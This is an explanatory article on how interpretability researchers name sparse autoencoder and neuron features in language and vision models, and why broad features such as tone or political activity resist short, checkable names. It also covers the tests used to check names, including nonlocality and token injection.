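# Naming high-level features in neural networks, and checking the names

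## What a feature is and how it gets a name

A large language model computes with long lists of numbers, and nobody labels those numbers when the model is built. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out what they stand for. Researchers break a network's internal state into features and give each one a short name. A feature is a direction or a single unit inside the network whose strength on a given text they can measure. Two typical names are "plants" and "the first word in a sentence", both examples from *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025). The second is easy to check from the punctuation, but the first takes some judgement, such as deciding whether a sawmill or a salad counts. Researchers also call these names labels, explanations, interpretations or descriptions.

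### Tokens, activations and neurons

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. In between it keeps one vector, a list of numbers, for each token in the text. The numbers that a network computes while it processes a text are its activations. At each layer the vector for token $i$ changes by addition, as *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) sets out:

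$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + m_i^{l}$$

Here $h_i^{l}$ is the vector after layer $l$, $a_i^{l}$ is the contribution of the layer's attention part, and $m_i^{l}$ is the contribution of its feed-forward part, usually called the MLP. Both parts add to the output of earlier layers instead of overwriting it. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream and generally credit this view to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

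Attention reads from the vectors of the current token and every token before it, while the MLP works only on the current position, as *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) explains. So by the middle of the network, the vector at an ordinary word like "right" may carry information about who is speaking, their mood, and a quarrel three sentences earlier. This is why broad features can exist. A researcher measures a feature at one token, but the reason for its strength there may lie anywhere in the preceding text.

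A neuron is one hidden unit of an MLP, and its output on a token is a single number. Early researchers named individual neurons, but many seemed to respond to unrelated things. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls the most famous case, a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. If that is right, researchers first have to find these directions, each of which mixes many neurons, and then name them instead of the neurons.

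Some researchers no longer accept this. Cammarata now argues that researchers misread the classic evidence, and estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in one open model have one main role when positive and negative activations are counted separately. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, likewise found that most neurons in another model have a single role or one that far outweighs the rest. Shone and Dunlap (2026) observe in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that most tools nevertheless work on learned features and few on neurons. The dispute matters less for naming, because someone still has to describe what a neuron with one role does, and that description can be wrong in the same ways as a description of a learned feature.

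### What a sparse autoencoder does

Learned features usually come from a sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a second model that researchers train on the activations of the first. It has two layers. The encoder takes an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ and computes a strength for each feature $i$. With the symbols simplified, the formula that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, use is:

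$$s_i = \max(0,\; \mathbf{e}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + c_i)$$

Here $s_i$ is the strength, and training sets both the weights $\mathbf{e}_i$ and the constant $c_i$. The maximum, an operation known as ReLU, turns any negative number into zero, so a feature is either off or on to some positive degree. When it is on, researchers say that it fires. The decoder then tries to rebuild the original vector from the strengths of all $F$ features:

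$$\mathbf{r} = \mathbf{k} + s_1\mathbf{d}_1 + s_2\mathbf{d}_2 + \dots + s_F\mathbf{d}_F$$

Each feature has one column of the decoder matrix, $\mathbf{d}_i$, which is its direction in the network's activation space. The rebuilt vector $\mathbf{r}$ is a constant $\mathbf{k}$ plus a weighted sum of those directions. Training adjusts both layers to make the following loss, averaged over many activation vectors, small:

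$$\text{loss} = \|\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{r}\|^2 + \lambda\,\big(s_1\|\mathbf{d}_1\| + s_2\|\mathbf{d}_2\| + \dots + s_F\|\mathbf{d}_F\|\big)$$

The first term grows as the reconstruction gets worse. The second grows with the strength of every feature that fires, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this term. The second term includes the length of the decoder column because training could otherwise shrink all the strengths and lengthen the columns to compensate, which would reduce the penalty without turning any feature off.

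This penalty makes the features worth naming. An autoencoder with far more features than input dimensions could copy its input in endless ways, most of which would spread every concept over thousands of units. The penalty favours solutions in which few features fire at once. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features fired on any one token. A researcher can therefore describe what the model represents at a given token with a list of a few hundred features. Because each feature fires rarely, the researcher can also study it through a small collection of passages that may have something in common.

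A feature may have a clear meaning, but it doesn't have to, because the loss used to train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't reward meaning. Templeton and colleagues describe their objective as only a proxy for interpretability. Their reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so feature names can't describe the remaining variance, which could be up to 35%. About 65% of the features in the largest SAE were dead, meaning they never fired on a sample of 10 million tokens.

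### Low-level and high-level features

One short prompt can activate features of very different breadth. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet the unfinished text *John says, "I want to be alone right now." John feels*. One feature that fired responds to the word "alone", and another responds to "be" in "want to be" and similar phrases. These features are low-level because a particular word, word part, position or grammatical form determines whether they fire. The same SAE also has features for particular positions in a list, whatever the list contains.

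Of two other features that fired on John's sentence, one tracks a need or desire to be alone and the other tracks sadness. The examples that activate the first most strongly include people who need "some time to himself" or "space to think", without the word "alone". Both are high-level features because their firing depends on meaning spread over a stretch of text. They also did the most to make "sad" more likely than "happy" as the model's next word.

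Tone can have its own feature too. The 34-million-feature SAE has one for sarcastic praise, which fires on lines like "Your brain is so big that it sticks out from your ears!" The 1-million-feature SAE has one for sycophantic praise, which is meant to sound sincere. Another high-level feature fires on errors in code, including misspelled variable names, division by zero and invalid input to a function. Templeton and colleagues found that it did not fire on typos in English prose, so it is not a general typo detector. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives a low-level example that is closer to one, a feature that fires on "freind", "adress" and "recieve".

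The difference between low-level and high-level features is one of degree. Lin, Sondhi and Qi (2026), in *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality*, ranked features of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, by how widely the tokens that influence each feature are scattered through the text. A detector for the name "Robert" was at the narrow end, a feature for words that connect a relative clause was in the middle, and a feature for expressions of uncertainty was at the wide end. They also point out that a name can hide this difference. Two features may both be named "beauty" even though one fires on the word itself and the other on the description of a beautiful scene.

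Any line across this range is a convention. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) shows a language model ten passages on which a feature fires strongly, and counts the feature as semantic if a single concept is the best explanation of at least six of them and no surface rule is enough by itself. Surface rules include exact words, fixed phrases, punctuation, local syntax and named entities. The best-known feature of Claude 3 Sonnet, for the Golden Gate Bridge, would therefore probably count as a surface feature, even though it fires on sentences about the bridge in several languages and on photographs of it. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) sorts features by name alone. A language model keeps the names that concern a concept, topic, object or style and drops those about formatting, grammar or sentence scaffolding. This takes less computation, but the sorting can be no more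 accurate than the names, and it would treat the two "beauty" features alike.

### The standard naming procedure

Most names today come from a procedure that needs no human reader. It goes back to a 2023 project in which GPT-4 wrote explanations for the neurons of GPT-2, an older and much smaller model. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) built an open version for SAE features in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, and their settings are fairly typical in scale.

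The first step is to run a corpus through the model and record where each feature fires. Paulo and colleagues used 10 million tokens of general text, split into 256-token passages. Even that much text can be too little for rare features. In an SAE of 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, about 15% never fired on the sample, which left no examples to base their names on.

The next step is to select passages for each feature. Researchers have traditionally used the top-activating examples, the passages on which the feature fires most strongly. Paulo and colleagues found that these alone can produce names that are too narrow, and they also used passages on which the feature fires more weakly. They took 40 examples per feature, each 32 tokens long, marked the tokens on which the feature fires, and listed the strengths afterwards. A passage has many properties, and the marks show which tokens the name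 has to account for.

The marked passages then go to the explainer, a language model that writes a name based on examples. Here the explainer was Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, an open model from Meta. For one feature, the passages included "will return to", "quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat", and the name began "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change, often indicating a return". This is a decent summary, though it is slightly odd that it puts the grammar before the idea.

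Finally, a language model called the scorer tests the name. It receives the name and a mix of passages, and predicts which ones make the feature fire. The more accurate the predictions, the higher the name's score. There is no known correct name to compare with, only the record of where the feature fired. Kim and colleagues worry about a loop in which language models both write and judge the names with little human oversight.

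The procedure is also weak on broad features, because the explainer sees only 32 tokens at a time, perhaps two dozen English words. If it has to name the mood of a long argument, each excerpt gives it just one or two sentences. Paulo and colleagues expect the procedure to explain features active over longer contexts poorly, and they leave those features to future work.

### Why not name them by hand, and what the names are for

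A careful person does better with a single feature, at least when free to try new inputs, as the code-error example suggests, but there are too many features to name by hand. Kim and colleagues report that a typical SAE has between 16,384 and 262,144 features, and that earlier studies usually checked about a hundred by hand. At five minutes per feature, the smallest of these SAEs would take one person about eight months of full-time work, and a model can have an SAE at every layer (Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers). The largest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet has about 12 million features that are not dead, which would take one person about 500 years at the same rate. Paulo and colleagues estimate that their explainer can name a million features for $200.

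People want names first of all so that they can find things. Templeton and colleagues compare a label to a "variable name" that lets a researcher see at a glance what a feature is probably about. Auditors, who look for hidden or unwanted behaviour in a model, use names this way. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) picked out neurons by their top-activating passages, automated descriptions and effect on the output. They report that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had been trained further.

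Names also make diagrams of a model's computation readable. Each node in such a diagram is a feature, and each arrow shows a feature's influence on another feature or on the output. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) advises readers to treat the diagram as a hypothesis about the computation and to check the arrows by experiment. Templeton and colleagues give an example, which they admit is somewhat cherry-picked. They asked Claude 3 Sonnet to complete a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, and switched off the active features one at a time to see which mattered most for the answer, "Sacramento". The top five were named Kobe Bryant, California, Capitals, Los Angeles and Los Angeles Lakers. With these names, the result looks like a chain of inference, which a reader could not see from the features' serial numbers alone.

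The fourth feature shows how much the explanation depends on the names. The examples printed for this "Los Angeles" feature are two phone numbers, two web addresses at the University of California, Los Angeles, and one headline about the city's traffic. A few lines later, Templeton and colleagues call it the "Los Angeles area code feature". The two names suggest rather different steps by which the model reaches the answer "Sacramento".

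A hypothetical feature gives a simpler example. It fires on people taking political action: a candidate campaigning door to door, dockworkers going on strike, neighbours petitioning the council against a bypass, or a trade association lobbying a senator. Passages about these actions need not share any distinctive words. However, the feature's strongest examples all come from election campaigns. If an explainer were given only those, the name "election campaigns" would fit every passage it had.

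## Why a broad feature resists a short name

The name "election campaigns" is wrong for the constructed feature, but none of the passages the explainer saw could have exposed the mistake, and a more capable explainer would probably have made it too. Broad features are hard to name partly because whoever names them sees poor evidence, and partly because their meanings overlap, have gradual boundaries and sometimes match no existing word.

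### The marked word is often not the evidence

Researchers usually examine a feature by reading passages in which some words are shaded. In DECODE, the tool that Kim and colleagues built for checking names, a token's background gets darker the more strongly the feature fires on it. The shading shows where the feature fired, but not which earlier words made it fire. When a feature responds to the word "alone", the shaded word is the one that made it fire, so a reader can name the feature from the display.

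Suppose the constructed feature fires on this passage: "By March they had four thousand signatures. On Tuesday the neighbours carried the boxes up the steps of the town hall." The darkest shading might fall on "boxes" or "steps". Someone who works from the shaded words will think of containers or buildings. They have to read the previous sentence to learn that the boxes hold a petition, and they can't do that if the excerpt begins at "On Tuesday".

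Some broad features avoid this problem because their subject has its own vocabulary. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) lists the tokens that contribute most to each of several neurons. One list includes "poll", "Romney", "delegates", "recount" and "pundits", which readily suggest the name "Elections and Political Polling". The list for a neuron named "Informal Language and Expressions" is harder to interpret. It includes helpful words such as "kinda", "weird" and "annoying", but also "You", "seems", "With" and fragments such as "ccess" and "ngth". Few of these are informal on their own. A reader would recognise the tone much more easily from a paragraph with many such words than from any one of them.

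The evidence can also come after the marked word. Cammarata describes a neuron for the Titanic that also seemed to have several unrelated functions. Closer inspection showed that it often fired just before the word "boat". The analysis tool had not revealed this because it only showed the preceding context.

### Several names fit the same passages

Topic, tone, speaker and genre tend to occur together. A report from an election rally is about politics, quotes a candidate, repeats some heated language and follows the conventions of a news story. If the examples that activate a feature most strongly are all reports like this, "politics", "candidates speaking", "angry rhetoric" and "news coverage" all describe them correctly, and more examples of the same sort won't help anyone choose between those names.

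Neuronpedia, a public website with pages for a very large number of features, gives two rival names of this kind for a real feature of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. One explainer named it "political attacks", and another wrote that it detects mentions of political parties and partisan organisations, such as "Democrats" and "GOP". A passage in which one party attacks the other supports both names. To tell which name fits better, a researcher would need an attack on a mayor that mentions no party, or a list of parties that contains no attack.

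On Neuronpedia, a second feature of the same model has the name "objectivity and neutrality" and a longer one about labels for political stance, such as "dovish/neutral/hawkish". The word "neutral" fits both names, and perhaps one explainer labeled it as an attitude and the other as an option on a form. Another feature on Neuronpedia has names that differ even more: "answering questions", a chatbot's stock disclaimer ("As an AI language model…"), and language about perceived political bias and the comparison of parties. All three could fit one conversation in which a user asks which party is better and the chatbot begins its answer with the disclaimer. This is a guess, and visitors can't check it on the site because it lists no known activations for this feature.

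Rival names can also have the same subject and differ only in breadth. For one feature of Gemma-2-9B, Neuronpedia lists "elements related to political campaigning and electoral processes", "political campaigns" and "campaigns". Two versions of Google's Gemini wrote the last two names by the same method. The difference hardly matters for quick browsing, but "campaigns" also covers advertising and war. If the feature doesn't fire on those, someone using that name to predict when it fires will make errors that they would avoid with "political campaigns".

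Abstract meanings pose a further problem because people usually express them through concrete things. In *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026) collected 269,610 icons for 1,355 abstract concepts that have a conventional picture. An icon for "angry" may show fire, an upset face and pinkish colours. They traced how two kinds of image model get from the icon to the concept. Features for colours and simple shapes dominate the early layers, features for objects such as fire come next, and the abstract concept follows. Intervening on the intermediate features confirmed that the models use them to reach the concept.

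To name a feature, Ding and colleagues correlate its strength across the icons with the presence of each concrete word, then drop any word that doesn't apply to the icon being described. A feature for both red things and circles therefore gets only the name "red" on a red icon without a circle. This works as long as the cues sometimes appear separately. If every angry icon had flames and no other icon did, "fire" and "angry" would correlate equally well with the feature, and more icons of the same kind would not show which name was right. The same problem arises in text, where a feature for grief may fire mostly on funerals, and "funerals" will look like the safer name because a reader can point to a funeral in the text.

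### The concept has no edge to point to

Broad features often respond weakly to a wide range of related things. Cammarata mentions a neuron for Donald Trump that also fires weakly on MAGA hats and on people connected with him. The Titanic neuron fires weakly on other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period. The name "Donald Trump" describes the strong activations well but leaves out the weaker ones. Whoever names a neuron has to decide how weak an activation the name should cover, and Cammarata is somewhat against imposing one standard on all neurons.

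The constructed feature might fire strongly on a candidate knocking on doors, less on a petition, still less on a letter to the editor, and faintly on someone grumbling about bus fares. People disagree about whether a letter to the editor is political action. The feature and the phrase "political action" both have unclear boundaries, and there is no reason those boundaries should match.

Narrow features can also have strange boundaries, but a reader is more likely to notice them. One of the three experts who tested DECODE for Kim and colleagues compared two features of Gemma-2-9B. One fired on words that begin with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford". The other fired only on "state". The first feature seemed to cover every "sta" word except "state", an exception that has nothing to do with meaning. Each feature's name had looked fine on its own, and the expert noticed the exception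 only because the examples were side by side. If the constructed feature had a similar gap, with another feature firing on all passages about trade unions, a researcher couldn't find it by scanning a list of words and would have to think of checking passages about unions.

### There may be no everyday phrase

Nothing in a network's training requires its groupings to match an English noun phrase. Cammarata argues that neurons grow offshoots as training goes on. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step makes sense, but the shortest accurate name for the neuron is more or less its history. *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026), a journalist's account of Cammarata's essay, describes how a neuron that starts with fields of yellow rapeseed might spread to other yellow things,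 then round things, dogs in flower fields and finally broccoli. Someone who saw only the rapeseed and the broccoli would think the neuron made no sense.

It is hard to show that a feature has no short name, because one may exist that nobody has found. The neuron that responds to cat faces and car fronts was for years the standard example of one without a sensible name. According to 高, a new analysis found that it detects V shapes. A fox's pointed face, a jet of flame and the spray from a fireboat all increase its activation, while round things decrease it. Researchers had been looking for a kind of object rather than a shape.

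### Easy and hard neurons in Cammarata's essay

The new analysis of that neuron comes from the same essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which drew a lot of attention in October 2026. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, calls it informal and a working hypothesis. The figures for language models come from preliminary audits of Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B, again with positive and negative activations counted separately. Besides the roughly 90% with one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and about 2 to 4% are not yet understood.

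This scheme counts a neuron as easy if its activations share one subject, perhaps with some related offshoots, and as hard if nobody can say why they belong together. That division differs from narrow and broad, because a neuron that responds only to condescension could still be difficult to name from its examples. The percentages also aren't broken down by tone, relationships between people or political activity. The neuron closest to politics is the Trump neuron, but it tracks a named person, which is about the easiest thing to name. The essay's figures are therefore no evidence that political activity is harder or easier to name than other subjects.

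The essay shows how much a verdict of "uninterpretable" depends on the tools. A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The models and criteria have changed since then, so 1.7% and 90% aren't directly comparable, but he attributes much of the difference to better tools and modern models. In his image models, broad features could still be easy to name. A network with fewer neurons had one neuron for many kinds of car, which could be named "car". In one experiment, he cut a layer of 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. All ten were readable, and one neuron for curves and rings replaced ten earlier detectors for curves at different angles.

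Other researchers are less impressed. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*. It also cites Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. The technical companion paper by Tigges and colleagues claims that a model needs only a small share of its neurons on any one token. In another reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) tested this claim on 23 open models and found that the share falls as models grow, but the number of neurons rises. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest. Even if each of those neurons has a clear name, the reader has many more names to put together in a larger model.

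### Sorting 16,384 features by what went wrong

The study by Kim and colleagues is more relevant to the question because one of its categories is for names that miss the context. They took one SAE with 16,384 features, trained on layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B. For each feature they collected 20 passages, five from each of four bands of activation strength, and three names, one each from the explainers Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

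Every name then received three scores. The detection score comes from the standard test, in which the scorer uses the name to pick out passages where the feature fires. For the fuzz score, the scorer judges whether the marked tokens in a passage are the ones that make the feature fire. The embedding score is computed without a scorer, by comparing a numerical representation of the name with representations of the passages. Llama was the scorer and also wrote a third of the names.

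They also measured how far the three explainers agreed. A program cuts each name into phrases and puts phrases with similar meanings into groups. Each explainer has a total weight of 1, divided equally among its phrases. For three explainers the agreement score works out as

$$S = \frac{1}{3}\sum_k \frac{E_k - 1}{2}\,W_k$$

where $E_k$ is the number of explainers with a phrase in group $k$ and $W_k$ is the combined weight of the phrases in it. A phrase that only one explainer used adds nothing, because $E_k - 1$ is then zero. If two explainers had written "election campaigns" for the constructed feature and the third "public protest", $S$ would be one third. If all three had written "election campaigns", $S$ would reach its maximum of 1 and the name would still be wrong. Kim and colleagues recognise that explainers can share a bias, which is why they use the three test scores too. Their choice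 of passages would also help here, since strikes and petitions might turn up in the weaker bands.

Three experts with research experience in interpretability, labeled P1, P2 and P3 in the study, each spent about two hours sorting features into five categories. They began with pairs of similar features, then judged whether the names of single features were adequate and decided what was wrong with the inadequate ones. Each gave between 85 and 106 features a final category by hand. A classifier trained on those decisions then sorted the rest. The shares below are for all 16,384 features.

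| Category | Meaning | P1 | P2 | P3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-Explained | The names capture what the examples share | 51.3% | 46.2% | 44.7% |
| Noisy Activation | The examples have no coherent pattern | 43.5% | 45.0% | 46.5% |
| Missed Syntax | The names leave out a shared surface pattern, such as a word part | 0.4% | 7.2% | 5.0% |
| Missed Context | The names leave out a shared topic, domain or tone | 4.5% | 1.5% | 3.6% |
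| Incoherent Splitting | Two features divide one concept arbitrarily | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

If explainers regularly failed on broad features, Missed Context should be much more common than Missed Syntax. It is for P1, but Missed Syntax is more common for P2 and P3, and P3 remarked that surface patterns were easier to overlook than semantic ones. These numbers are weak evidence either way, because the three Missed Context shares include only two, three and two features that the experts labelled by hand. The classifier labelled all the others.

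To check the sorting, one of the researchers, with help from the language model Claude Opus 4.8, made a separate set of labels for the 233 features that at least one expert had finished by hand. This set had 16 cases of Missed Syntax and 11 of Missed Context. The comparison used macro-F1, which averages a score over the five categories. The score falls with both missed cases and false alarms, and equals 1 for perfect agreement. The experts' labels scored between 0.60 and 0.65, and the classifier's only between 0.23 and 0.29. Kim and colleagues call the distinction between the two "Missed" categories unreliable.

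The study also has no count of how many of the 16,384 features were broad, so its 4% Missed Context share is hard to interpret. That share would mean a high failure rate among broad features if only a tenth of the features were broad, and a low one if half were.

Another category, Noisy Activation, covers close to half of the features. Kim and colleagues attribute these to the SAE, and in many cases they are probably right. But an expert who sees no pattern in twenty passages will choose this category whether the pattern is absent or too spread out to see. Some of the hardest broad features may well be in this group, counted as failures of the SAE rather than the explainer.

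The sessions also showed that a proposed name can influence the person checking it. P2 tended to read the explainers' phrases before the passages. For one feature the phrase was "missing", and P2 rejected the names after finding few matches for it. P2 later noticed that the passages expressed the idea in other words, such as "citation omitted", and accepted the names. The same happened with two more features. P1 and P3, who formed their own idea from the passages first, had no such reversals. Reading the phrases first made P2 too strict, apparently because P2 was looking for something close to the word while the feature responded to the meaning. The more common worry is that a proposed name will make a checker too generous. This is one person and three features, so it is an observation about a way of working and hardly a measured effect.

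### Confident names for the wrong thing

Evidence on how a larger group of people name features comes from vision models. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 participants, who studied SAE features from six such models. For each feature, participants saw an artificial image that activates it strongly, nine real images that also do, and heatmaps of where in those images it fires. Some participants then clicked where they expected the feature to fire in a new image. Others wrote a short description of the feature and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

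The researchers had no correct descriptions to compare these with, so they used two substitutes. Plausibility is the similarity between a description and the image regions that activate the feature, measured by a model that represents text and images in the same space. Agreement is the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature. Confidence correlated only weakly with plausibility (0.34) and agreement (0.30).

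People were most confident about the features of DINOv2, a model from Meta, with an average confidence of 3.68 out of 5. Yet DINOv2 came last for agreement and second to last for plausibility. It also had the lowest score on the clicking task, 71, where chance is 50 and the best model scored 86. Colin and colleagues conclude that a model can feel more interpretable than it is. They also found that participants named some features confidently but inaccurately, and others accurately but without much confidence.

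The label "inaccurate" is based on a similarity score, which may undervalue an unusual but correct description. The participants were members of the public looking at pictures, and experts reading text might be better at judging how certain to be. Still, nobody told the participants afterwards whether a description was right. Researchers naming text features don't find out either unless they run a test, and a coherent description feels like a discovery even without one.

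Across the study's six models, people also did better with features whose activations were concentrated in a small part of the image. A model's performance on its ordinary tasks made no difference to their scores. DINOv3, whose training deliberately encourages such local features, scored 79.6 on the clicking task, against 71 for DINOv2. The study compared only six models, and compared them as wholes, so it doesn't prove that a spread-out feature is harder to name than a compact one in the same model. Still, the result comes from measuring people, and it is what the argument about shaded words would predict.

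### Hard to find and hard to check

The claim that broad features are hard to name rests more on argument than on measurement. None of these studies compares how well the same people or explainers name broad and narrow text features. The rival names on Neuronpedia show that several descriptions can suit one feature, but they are individual cases and don't show how common the problem is. Some broad features are clearly easy to name. Elections have a distinctive vocabulary, and so does geopolitics, the topic of another neuron in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*. Political activity is likely to be easy to name when it takes the form of an election and harder when it's a strike or a petition, which would explain why "election campaigns" is such a tempting name for the constructed feature. Tone and relationships should be harder on average, though this is only an inference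 from their having fewer words of their own.

A feature can be "hard to name" because the name is hard to find or because it is hard to check. The name for the V-shape neuron was hard to find, but checking it only required showing the network other V shapes and some circles. With tone, checking is often harder than finding the name. "Sarcastic" comes to mind at once, but two careful readers may disagree about whether a given line is sarcastic. If a prediction based on that name fails, the name may be wrong, or the reader may have used the word differently from whoever wrote it. Names for low-level features tend to be easy to find and check, though one such name may fit many features.

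Some checks are also too easy to pass. Earlier studies of image features showed people two new images and asked which one made the feature fire. Colin and colleagues repeated this with example images that carried almost no information about the feature, so people should have been right half the time. They were right 60.0% of the time for one model and 53.6% for another. Colin and colleagues explain that people can work out what a feature is not about and choose the other image. An earlier study had ranked the first model as more interpretable, by 83% to 80%, but the ranking reverses when the scores are measured from these new baselines, because the second model's score is further above its baseline.

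Automatic scores can similarly be too high. Kim and colleagues sorted their features by the scores alone, with no experts. Of the features that their reference labels put under Noisy Activation, they identified only 10% correctly and labelled 58% as Well-Explained.

P3 wanted to type in a new sentence and see whether the feature fires, which the tool didn't allow. Users can't rely on fixed examples to answer a question that nobody had in mind when collecting them. For the constructed feature, testing one sentence about a dockworkers' strike that mentions no candidate or ballot would be enough to show that "election campaigns" is too narrow.

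## Testing whether a feature responds to meaning or to particular words

Suppose the constructed feature fires on the dockworkers' strike, which suggests the name "political action". The feature might respond only to words such as "ballot", "petition" and "strike". It would then also fire on a strike in bowling and miss a boycott described in other words. Before trusting an abstract name, a researcher can measure how many tokens influence the feature, insert its trigger words into unrelated text, and reword the passages that make it fire.

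### Feature nonlocality

The measurement that needs the least judgement is feature nonlocality, which Lin and colleagues introduced in August 2026. They take a token where the feature fires and compute how much the feature's strength there would change if the input vector of each token up to that point changed slightly. This rate of change is a gradient, and one backward pass through the network gives it for every token at once. The rest is arithmetic:

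$$J(t)=\left\|\frac{\partial s}{\partial \mathbf{x}_t}\right\|^2,\qquad p(t)=\frac{J(t)}{\sum_{t'}J(t')},\qquad H=-\sum_t p(t)\log_2 p(t)$$

Here $s$ is the feature's strength at the firing token, $\mathbf{x}_t$ is the input vector of token $t$, and $J(t)$ is that token's influence. Dividing each influence by the total gives shares $p(t)$ that add up to 1. The nonlocality $H$ is the entropy of those shares, in bits. Lin and colleagues usually average it over the feature's 32 strongest firings, using a window of 128 tokens that ends at the firing token. The highest possible value is therefore $\log_2 128 = 7$ bits.

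If one token has all the influence, its share is 1 and $H$ is 0 bits. If 32 tokens have equal influence, each has a share of 1/32 and $H$ is $\log_2 32 = 5$ bits. If one token has half the influence and 16 others divide the other half equally, each of the 16 has a share of 1/32, and

$$H=\tfrac12\cdot 1+16\cdot\tfrac1{32}\cdot 5=3 \text{ bits.}$$

Equal influence from eight tokens also gives 3 bits. The number alone doesn't show whether a feature depends mainly on one word or on a short phrase, so it helps to look at the individual shares as well.

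In layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the feature for the name "Robert" has a nonlocality of about 1 bit, as if two tokens had equal influence. The feature for words that connect a relative clause has about 3.2 bits, which corresponds to nine tokens. The feature for expressions of uncertainty has about 5 bits, or 32 tokens.

The nonlocality measure ignores how far away the influential words are. In the petition passage, the feature might fire on "boxes" only because "signatures" came earlier. If "signatures" had all the influence, $H$ would be 0, just as it would if the feature responded to the word "boxes" itself. The measure also depends on the same strongest examples that can mislead an explainer. If the constructed feature's 32 strongest firings all come from election reports, where the word "ballot" may be enough to make it fire, its nonlocality could be low even though it needs much more context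 to respond to a strike.

It is safest to compare features' nonlocality within one layer and one corpus. Nonlocality generally rises through the first half of a network and then levels off. Lin and colleagues ranked the same features by nonlocality on encyclopedia articles, school mathematics problems and Python code. In Gemma-2-2B the rankings were similar, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.92, but in Llama-3-8B the average correlation was only 0.40 to 0.61, depending on the layer. Part of that gap is noise from the limited number of firings per feature.

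Images allow a more direct version of the same idea. *Beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a test that uses two overlapping crops of one picture. The region they share has identical pixels but different surroundings. If a feature's activation in that region changes a lot between the crops, the feature depends on context.

### Two features named "beauty"

Nonlocality can distinguish features that share a name, such as the two "beauty" features, which Lin and colleagues offer as an illustration but did not measure. One fires on the word itself, so nearly all the influence on it comes from that token. It would fire just as well in "beauty salon" or in a complaint that a film lacks beauty. The other might fire on a description of a still lake at dawn with a mountain reflected in it. No single word there means "beautiful", so the model has to combine the lake, the light and the reflection, and the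 influence is spread across the words for all three.

An explainer may call both features "beauty" because both sets of passages are about beauty, but the name doesn't show how much text the model needed to recognise the subject.

Lin and colleagues measured the nonlocality of four features in Gemma-2-2B that have similar names. The feature named "conditional language and uncertainty expressions" has a nonlocality of 5.09 bits, which means it depends on more than thirty tokens. Another, named "conditional language indicating possibility or potential outcomes", has 1.44 bits and depends on only two or three tokens. The other two have 3.20 and 3.36 bits. The names give a reader no reason to expect such a large difference.

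A feature with low nonlocality can still respond to meaning. For example, one that fires on "beautiful", "gorgeous" and "schön" would depend on one token at a time, but those words share a meaning. Nonlocality measures how much of the text affects the feature, so a researcher needs other tests to find out which property of the text it responds to.

### Twenty-one features that marked a position

Lin and colleagues used the measure to audit 25 features of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, an open model trained for step-by-step reasoning. They repeated a selection method from an earlier project, choosing features whose strength on harmful requests changed sharply when the same requests appeared inside a longer text. They found that 21 of the 25 had a nonlocality of 0. These features fire almost exclusively on the first token of a plain request, so they turn off when other text comes before it.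 Their change in strength is therefore not evidence that they track harmful intent.

The score of 0 is not proof by itself, because a feature that fires on the first token of a text has no earlier tokens to depend on and scores 0 whatever it represents. The stronger evidence is that the features stopped firing when the same words appeared in a different position. A name such as "harmful requests" would have matched the selected examples but been wrong. Amplifying the 21 features (a technique called steering) still made the model safer in tests, but that is not evidence for the name.

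### Token injection

Unlike nonlocality, which measures influence within passages where the feature already fires, token injection starts with passages where the feature has no reason to fire. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) developed the test in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* for features that earlier researchers had associated with reasoning. Reasoning text has its own vocabulary, such as "wait", "but" and "therefore", so a feature that responds to one of these words would look like a reasoning feature to anyone who only compared reasoning text with ordinary text.

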